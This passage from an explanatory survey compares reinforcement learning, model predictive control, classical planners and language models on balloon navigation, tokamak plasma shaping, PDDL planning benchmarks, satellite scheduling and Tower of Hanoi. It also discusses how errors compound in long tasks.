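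StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back, while Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and prioritized staying inside the circle, sometimes near its edge. Greaves and Castro also report that learned policies can sink in the afternoon, while solar power is available, to store energy for the night. A balloon that has already pumped in its ballast can rise after dark using almost no power.

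The test location made station-keeping easier. *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary by the atmospheric physicist Scott Osprey published with the *Nature* paper, explains that station-keeping needs winds that change direction with height, and that the equatorial stratosphere provides them for months at a time. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably added useful winds during the test. Osprey thought the system might struggle elsewhere, though this casts more doubt on its success rate in other places than on its advantage over StationSeeker.

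### A planner that outperformed the learned policy

StationSeeker was a set of hand-written rules, so the Pacific test couldn't show whether a learned policy was better than a good planner. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, made that comparison in the public simulator. Their controller plans during the flight:

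1. It generates about a hundred rough plans, most of which send the balloon to a randomly chosen height and keep it there.
2. It predicts where each plan would take the balloon over the next 12 hours and selects the best.
3. It improves that plan by gradient descent, making repeated small changes to the actions that reduce the predicted distance from the station and the risk of a flat battery.
4. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan and then starts again from the balloon's new position.

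Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner stayed in range 39.4 per cent of the time and Perciatelli44 31.8 per cent, a difference of about 1.8 hours a day. The planner also triggered the low-power safeguard less often, 8.7 times per flight compared with 22.1. It needed about 120 times as much computation per step, but each step still took only 0.13 seconds.

Both controllers had the same wind information, so better forecasts don't explain the result. The planner had the advantage of a balloon model that matched the test simulator exactly, whereas Loon had trained Perciatelli44 in its own simulator. But the planner still won when Pasetsky and colleagues gave it a much simpler balloon model. It no longer beat Perciatelli44 when forecast errors were about three times their usual size, because it treated its wind estimates as certain. The researchers didn't fly a real balloon, so the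 Pacific test remains the stronger evidence of performance outdoors.

Work on steerable balloons has continued since Loon closed. The company Aerostar (2025) reported that a balloon it describes as operating "semi-autonomously" flew for 336 days, longer than Loon's record of 312 days. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB* says Aerostar has demonstrated steering with reinforcement learning, but Aerostar didn't say in its announcement whether the 336-day flight used it.

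### Shaping plasma with magnetic coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. The plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but is more likely to drift up or down into the wall.

Engineers usually calculate the coil currents for a plasma shape in advance, then add separate controllers to correct the plasma's position, current and outline. Each new shape takes considerable expert work. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced this system on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

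The policy's inputs are magnetic sensor readings, the coil currents, and the target plasma current and shape. It sets the voltage on each of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It can't observe the plasma's outline directly, so it has to infer the relevant information from the magnetic measurements. The reward combines scores for each part of the target into a value between 0 and 1, with a large penalty if the plasma reaches a forbidden condition.

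The simulator, FGE, calculates how voltages change the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, then finds the shape at which magnetic force balances the plasma's pressure. It doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma, so Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile at random between training runs, within ranges taken from real experiments. The policy therefore had to work across those ranges. They also reproduced the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies.

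Training used an actor-critic method, which has two networks. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. The critic could be large and have a memory because it ran only during training. The actor had to compute each action within 50 microseconds, so it was small and had no memory. The critic could learn how hidden conditions and delays affected the plasma, and the actor could learn from the critic's estimates.

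### From the simulator to TCV

The policies ran on TCV with no further training. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the policy. In the basic test, the handover came 87 milliseconds into the discharge (a single run of the machine). The policy then controlled the plasma until about the one-second mark, raising its current, stretching it, moving it by 10 centimetres and finally reducing the current for a safe shutdown.

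Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in current and 2 centimetres in shape reasonable for the basic test. The errors below are root-mean-square averages, which give large errors extra weight.

| Target | Error in current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as wide | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
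| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake, which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In another experiment, the policy kept two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds planned. Degrave and colleagues think that existing methods could probably have done this, but only after a great deal of design work. These experiments compared the plasma with its targets, not with the results of another controller given the same targets. They are good evidence that the policy worked on the real machine and that engineers could specify new shapes easily, but they don't show that it was more accurate than conventional control.

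### Control steps and dependent decisions

One second of control on TCV takes 10,000 steps, more than sixty times the number of moves in a game of Go. Degrave and colleagues list "long time horizons" among the difficulties of the task, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Because each step lasted a tenth of a millisecond, about 95 per cent of the total weight on future rewards fell within the next 30 milliseconds.

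The policy could succeed with so little foresight because engineers had done the longer-term planning. They specified the sequence of target currents and shapes for the whole discharge, and the policy received the relevant target at each step. It chose voltages to achieve that target but did not decide, for example, whether to stretch the plasma before moving it.

Frequent feedback also contributed much to the controller's success. At the fastest instability in these tests, with a growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz, a small vertical displacement would grow tenfold in about 1.6 milliseconds if uncorrected. The controller must therefore react quickly, but it takes a new measurement every 0.1 milliseconds, so it can correct a slightly wrong voltage before the error becomes large.

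It is therefore more useful to ask whether later actions can easily undo a mistake than to count control steps, which are a poor measure of a task's horizon. On TCV, later actions usually can undo a mistake if they come soon enough, but the office manager can't take back notice on the lease.

Balloon navigation requires planning well ahead. A balloon that has drifted 100 kilometres away may need hours to return, and energy used early in the night can't be replaced before dawn. Pasetsky and colleagues tested their planner with different planning horizons. It did worse than the reinforcement learning controller Perciatelli44 with a horizon of 90 minutes and better with three hours. Performance peaked at 12 hours and was lower at 24, perhaps because the planner worked as if the winds would not change over time.

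Twelve hours is 240 control steps but probably involves far fewer real choices, since most of the rough plans move the balloon to one height and keep it there. The planner makes a new plan every 72 minutes, so a two-day flight of 960 control steps requires 40 plans.

### What the simulators cost

Both teams could draw on years of earlier work. X's *The Loon Collection* contains data from nearly 2,100 balloon flights between 2011 and 2021, and ERA5 provided a record of the world's winds that Loon didn't have to collect. Loon also ran millions of simulated flights to design its balloons before building the hardware, according to its *312 Days in the Stratosphere*, so its spending on simulation was not only for training the policy.

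EPFL, the Swiss university that runs the TCV tokamak, points to its plasma centre's decades of experience in plasma physics and control. The simulator, FGE, came out of a doctoral thesis there by Francesco Carpanese, who also worked on the DeepMind project. Training a policy in the simulator usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel.

That training produced a policy for one machine and a particular set of targets. The TCV network has an output for each of that tokamak's 19 coils, so it can't control a machine with a different arrangement. Degrave and colleagues expect their method to work on other tokamaks, but engineers would have to enter the new machine's details into the simulator, revise the rewards and train again. Any machine that a sudden loss of control could damage would also need a backup system, because the policy doesn't guarantee a stable plasma.

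Balloon policies also don't carry over to balloons with different controls. A latex balloon rises by dropping ballast and sinks by releasing helium, and it can't replace either, so it couldn't use a policy that relies on a rechargeable pump. *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* describes training a new policy for this kind of balloon. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025), at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, also built their own simulator to train controllers for short-duration balloons. The training method carries over from one task to another, but much of the work is in building the simulator and designing the reward.

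### Valuable problems that already have simulators

The need for a simulator may be less restrictive than it seems. Engineers routinely simulate expensive machines before building them, so for many valuable problems most of the work is already done. Degrave and colleagues note that designing a new tokamak normally produces all the information their simulator requires. A later update to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) also mentions the 2024 release of the code for TORAX, another plasma simulator.

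The simulator also does not have to be exact. FGE left out some of the physics, and Loon's forecasts were often wrong. Random variation in training prepared the policies for some of these errors, and feedback during operation corrected others. A program that makes a long plan and follows it without checking would need a much more accurate model.

This argument is strong when engineers understand a machine's physics, especially if they can also measure the results of each action quickly. It is weaker when the simulator omits the cause of failure. *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (2024) warns that uncertainty about wind and atmospheric effects can still create a large gap between simulation and reality, even in a field with extensive weather records. A simulator for an office move would have to predict the behavior of installers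 and landlords without any equations that describe it.

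## Formal planning problems, from Blocksworld to the International Planning Competition

A formal planning problem needs no separate simulator because its written description contains all the rules. Such problems test planning separately from the ability to learn how a physical system, such as a balloon or a plasma, behaves. Much of the evidence in the long debate over whether language models can plan also comes from these problems.

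### A planning problem in PDDL

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each description into two files (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, *LeanPlan*, 2026). The domain file defines the types of object, the actions, and the predicates, which are facts that can be true of objects. The task file lists the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end. Any fact the task file leaves out is false at the start.

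The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, list its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, and unstack it. In PDDL, stacking looks like this:

```
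(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack block x on block y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning that nothing is on it. Afterwards, x is on y, x is clear, y is no longer clear, the hand is empty, and everything else is unchanged.

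Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Six actions solve it:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Putting A on B right after the second action achieves half the goal, but B can't move with A on top of it, so the hand must take A off again. That route takes ten actions.

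Blocksworld with three blocks has only 22 states, including those in which the hand is holding a block. With ten blocks, it has nearly 59 million states in which the hand is empty.

### Searching with a heuristic

A classical planner is a program for problems like this one, in which every action has a certain result and nothing is hidden. It searches the tree of possible action sequences, and it decides where to look next with a *heuristic*, an estimate of how much work remains. The best-known method, A* search, always continues from the state with the lowest value of

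f = g + h

where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from there to the goal.

A planner can compute h for any problem by solving an easier version in which actions never make a fact false. In this relaxed Blocksworld, a block that was once clear stays clear, and a hand that was once empty can always pick something up. After the second action, all three blocks are on the table. If the hand then puts A on B, the plan has used four actions and the relaxed problem needs three more (unstack A, pick up B, stack B on C), so f = 7. If the hand puts B on C instead, the relaxed problem needs only two more, so f = 6. A* follows the second route and reaches the goal in six actions without exploring the first any further.

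The relaxed problem never needs more actions than the real one, so the length of its shortest plan never overestimates how many actions remain. Such a heuristic is called *admissible*, and A* with an admissible heuristic always returns the shortest possible plan. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is slow on large problems, so planners approximate it. Many planners also accept any valid plan instead of guaranteeing the shortest, an approach called satisficing planning.

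Even a crude relaxation can give a good idea of how hard a problem is. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a heuristic that adds up the relaxed cost of each part of the goal. Across three sets of problems, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. But it does badly when actions use up resources. In the Spanner domain, a worker collects spanners along a one-way path and tightens nuts at the end of it, and each spanner works only once. In the relaxed version a single spanner can tighten every nut, so the heuristic's estimate doesn't reflect the harm in walking past a spanner that the plan needs.

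### The worst case and the usual case

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A planning problem with n yes-or-no facts can have 2ⁿ states, and its shortest plan may have to pass through nearly all of them.

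If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, no program can solve every planning problem quickly. This limit applies to both language models and classical planners, so it can't be used to show which is better.

Some planning problems are easy to solve. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up takes at most four actions per block, although finding the shortest plan is hard. Spanner has an even simpler recipe: pick up every spanner on the way, then use a different one to tighten each nut. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to write such recipes as programs and prove that they solve every valid task in a domain. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. A proof-checking program confirmed each proof, though people had to specify which tasks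 counted as valid.

### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025), but the models of the time still failed most of them. They did worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but uninformative names for every action and predicate. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, yet some early models couldn't solve any of the renamed tasks. Critics concluded that the models were recalling text about blocks rather than working out what each action would do.

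To measure the effect of names, Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the predicate names in Blocksworld while leaving the structure of every problem unchanged. The language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the ordinary names to 40 per cent with all of them replaced. The model always produced a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible after the renaming.

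Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, proposed a way to use such models anyway. In his LLM-Modulo framework (2024), the language model generates a plan and a separate verifier simulates it action by action. If a precondition fails, the verifier reports the error and the model tries again. This works because checking a plan takes one pass through it, while finding one may take an enormous search. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Kambhampati holds that language models can help with planning but can't produce correct plans alone, because they have no internal world model.

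### New tasks from the planning competition

Planning researchers have compared their programs at the International Planning Competition since 1998, according to *Planner Museum* by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The 360 tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than a thousand actions.

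Each model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. VAL, a standard verification program, checked every plan. The researchers also ran three classical planners on the same tasks, each with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The table shows how many tasks were solved by the strongest of these planners, Scorpion Maidu, and by two of the language models. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced every name.

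| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (lift passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
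| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries by lorry) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 (but none of the disguised versions), and GPT-5 solved 205. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

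Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is less secure, because the model attempted each task only once. It also solved four more Transport tasks when the names were disguised than when they were ordinary, which suggests that its scores can vary by several tasks through luck. The other two planners were stronger than Scorpion Maidu in some domains, and choosing the best of the three for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. These results fit the word "rival" in the study's title better than "outperform".

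The totals also hide large differences between domains. Scorpion Maidu solved every Miconic task, nearly twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one and a half times as many Sokoban tasks. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same short pattern of actions repeats. Some of their advantage in Spanner may come from a known weakness of the planners they were compared with, since a heuristic that ignores whether objects have been used up is misleading there. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, and no simple rule avoids every such dead end.

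### Recognition behind the disguise

Disguising a problem hides its names but keeps its structure. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text, which is available through Google's API, that the model often identified the original domain. For example, it inferred that a grid with pushable objects was Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

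The disguise lowered the total by seven both in the four domains the model recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the four it did not, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained the model's success, the total should have fallen further in the unrecognised domains. The reasoning text may not show everything that influenced an answer, but these figures are hard to explain by memory of famous puzzles alone.

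Familiar names still helped the models. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Gemini also relied on known strategies. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which avoids search but can use more actions than necessary.

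The planners ran on one processor core and typically finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than a planner, even when they solve as many tasks.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

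Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached a more favourable conclusion about their company's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it Blocksworld problems in which several goal blocks lay buried in separate towers, and the model had to dig them out and stack them. It produced some shortest-possible plans for more than 100 goal blocks, whereas the classical planners had trouble beyond about 25. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, and the shortest plan followed a simple formula:

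shortest length = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

Stacking three goal blocks that have four, two and no blocks on top of them takes 16 actions, two for each of the six blocks removed and two for each of the two goal blocks then stacked. Because the goal blocks never shared a tower, the obvious method of clearing each one and then stacking them gives a shortest plan without any search. Even so, the model solved only about 58 per cent of these problems, and 21 per cent optimally, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of "near-perfect precision". When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the success rate stayed the same but the share solved optimally fell to 10 per cent, and many of the model's plans were 25 to 35 per cent too long. The model had apparently learned a good method for the simple case but no equally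 good one for the harder case.

A better use of language models for this purpose is to have them write the heuristic. In LeanPlan, GPT-5.6 Sol writes one heuristic for a whole domain and a proof that it never overestimates. The proof must show that the estimate is 0 at every goal and that no single action reduces it by more than that action's cost. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects the proof, and A* then uses the heuristic on new tasks without further help from the model.

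For example, the Miconic heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number in the lift and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. If the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger for floor 7, and two people are waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 7, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 2 = 7. The shortest plan also has seven actions: two moves, two boardings and three exits.

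Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on 900 competition tasks, some with 57 times as many objects as any training task in the same domain. It found shortest plans for 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading planner for finding shortest plans. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. Both systems failed on more than two-thirds of the tasks in each set.

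Models released after Gemini 3.1 Pro have mostly been used this way, to write planning software. At ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of the main conference on automated planning, Jendrik Seipp said that using a language model as the planner was "still rarely the best choice". He worked on both the competition study and LeanPlan, so he had good reason to favour either approach. Results on an online *leaderboard* kept by Corrêa support his view. A simple search program using heuristics written by GPT-5 solved 450 of 720 tasks (62.5 per cent) in the same eight domains. GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the newer tasks directly, though the two sets of tasks differ.

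### Satellite schedules

Space missions are a more practical test for planners, which must account for orbits, batteries and antennas. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on several such problems, including scheduling the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to contact distant spacecraft. The score averages the shares of requested antenna time that missions did not receive, giving large shortfalls extra weight, so lower is better. Six agents scored between 0.53 and 0.59, which was better than simple scheduling rules (nearly 0.9) but worse than a specialised optimisation program (0.30) and a reinforcement learning system (0.32). Every agent's schedule left at least one mission with no antenna time.

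The specialised program had more time than the agents, since earlier researchers had run it for about 20 hours and the agents had two. Newer agents have also done better. A revised version of the test, renamed AstroAgentBench, has seven types of problem, with only five test cases of each, and has been used to test agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best agents now match or beat the reference solvers on several types, but the solvers still lead on others and don't necessarily give the best possible schedules.

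The successful agents wrote their own solver for each case rather than writing out a schedule directly. They compared the solver's results with the official verifier's and corrected the solver when the two disagreed. One agent's orbit calculations were slightly wrong, so a camera tilted 30.041 degrees when the limit was 30. The verifier detected the error, and the agent fixed its code.

In one run, an agent skipped this check and relied on its own test of a set of stereo photographs. The official verifier rejected the plan, which scored zero. Of 175 runs, 12.6 per cent ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1 per cent with a valid plan that scored zero. These failures are a strong argument for Kambhampati's verifier, even though the models behind the agents now plan much better.

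### Translating problems for a planner

Another approach is to have a language model translate an ordinary description into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system and tested it on PlanBench in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 100 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld and from 7 to 100 per cent on a disguised delivery problem. It had little room to improve on Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97 per cent by itself. The two models may have differed in how long they reasoned before answering. A third language model judged the answers, and its verdicts on the same plans varied by several percentage points between runs.

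Translating problems into PDDL can also lower the success rate. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 per cent directly and only 20 per cent through PDDL.

A planner solves the problem it is given, even if that problem differs from the one the user intended. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always produced usable files for classical problems, but those files matched the intended problem less often. The mismatch was worst in PDDL 2.1, an extension that adds numbers and durations, where planners accepted most of the files though their structure was often wrong.

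Sometimes the problem description is at fault. La Malfa and colleagues found that a popular trip-planning test counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 lost marks for counting it only in the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading of the description.

### What "language models cannot plan" now means

The claim that language models cannot plan is out of date for fully described problems where any valid plan will do. A model that writes a valid plan of several hundred actions, with meaningless names and no tools, has kept track of what those actions do, which is hard to call anything but planning.

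Still, nobody should trust a language model's plan without checking it. A classical planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a long list of actions that looks like a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues could discard its faulty plans only because they had VAL, a plan verifier. Checking a plan takes little compute for these problems, so the weakness matters little in practice, but it matters much more where nobody can write a verifier.

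PDDL problems also meet all six conditions that Go and chess meet, including known rules and a stable world. Strong results on them are therefore weak evidence of how well a system plans when it must discover the rules or cope with partial observability. The problems also don't test whether an agent can carry out a long plan without mistakes.

Writing the office move in PDDL would remove most of its difficulty. Ordering the internet line would always have the effect "line working". Classical PDDL can't express the probability that the installer will be late, or represent a backlog that exists but is hidden from the planner. Above all, somebody would have to decide what to include in the description. If the manager forgot that the landlord wants proof of insurance, a planner could return a valid plan that fails on moving day because the movers can't use the goods lift.

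Specialists also make mistakes when specifying planning tasks. While checking the assumptions behind LeanPlan's proofs, Pereira and colleagues found a Floortile task in the competition's training set that listed one tile as both clear and occupied by a robot. A plan could have moved a second robot onto that tile, and any verifier using the same file would have accepted it.

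## Tower of Hanoi and the difficulty of carrying out a known plan

An agent that has a correct plan can still make a mistake while carrying it out. The Tower of Hanoi helps researchers distinguish this kind of failure from an inability to find a plan. The puzzle has three pegs, and the disks start on the first, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

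The solution is a short rule. To move d disks, the solver moves the top d − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and moves the other d − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(d) = 2 × M(d − 1) + 1. A single disk takes one move, so M(d) = 2ᵈ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Adding disks makes the task much longer, but each move is as easy to work out as before.

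### How errors compound

If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, its chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37 per cent.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of finishing. A system that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks in 73 per cent of attempts, with eight disks in 8 per cent, and with ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

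The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally difficult, and that the system never recovers from a mistake. If the system instead catches and repairs 90 per cent of its errors before they do permanent damage, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 steps the chance falls back to 37 per cent, so this rate of repair lets the system manage tasks ten times longer but does not remove the limit.

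Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps, H, that a system can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At a success rate of 50 per cent, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises H from 69 steps to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task that can be completed at that rate.

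### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that language models were a dead end. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce each token from the tokens before it. In posts copied on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun defines e as the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He writes that training can reduce e, but that solving the problem would require models that are not autoregressive. He first presented the argument in 2023 and still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

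LeCun's argument depends on the same three assumptions. He acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong one, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements suggesting that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If the number of difficult tokens stops growing, a longer answer need not be less reliable.

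The most important assumption, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes explicitly, is that later tokens never undo an earlier error. But a model can correct a wrong intermediate answer later in its output, as a commenter points out in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. Software around the model can also check for errors and backtrack, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests.

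LeCun's formula could be defended by his definition, under which a wrong token that the model can still correct never left the tree of correct answers. But e then counts only errors that nothing later corrects, and it may be tiny. The formula also applies to any system or person that makes uncorrected errors at a steady rate, not just to autoregressive models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, reasonably treats the algebra as sound and asks whether it describes the systems people run.

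### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported a collapse of the kind the formula predicts, but gave a different explanation. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles of adjustable size:

- Tower of Hanoi
- Blocksworld
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers change places
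- River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross by boat under rules about who may be together

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that did not write out their reasoning. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked the moves with a simulator.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution rule made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might be close to a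 fundamental barrier.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that the solution for 13 disks, at ten tokens a move, needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the output limit. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and in a corrected version Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues instead that models cut their answers short because they judge them too long. The Apple results also count against this explanation, because stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first one in the 12-disk puzzle before move 50, or roughly 500 tokens into its list.

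Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. Failures on those puzzles should not count against the models. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the plan, but no evidence that they could carry it out, because the computer running the program makes the moves.

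Apple's results are therefore clearer evidence of poor execution than of poor reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports that reading. Its test gave models an explicit rule for each move of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order, so that the models could not rely on a memorised solution. Their accuracy fell as it would if small random errors accumulated. But a fixed error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, since the individual moves are no harder.

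The supposed limit has also risen since then. In the formal planning tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions, which is longer than the full solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested execution more directly by giving models both the plan and all the necessary facts. Each prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

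Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record of mistakes with another mistake.

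*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this effect:

error rate at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

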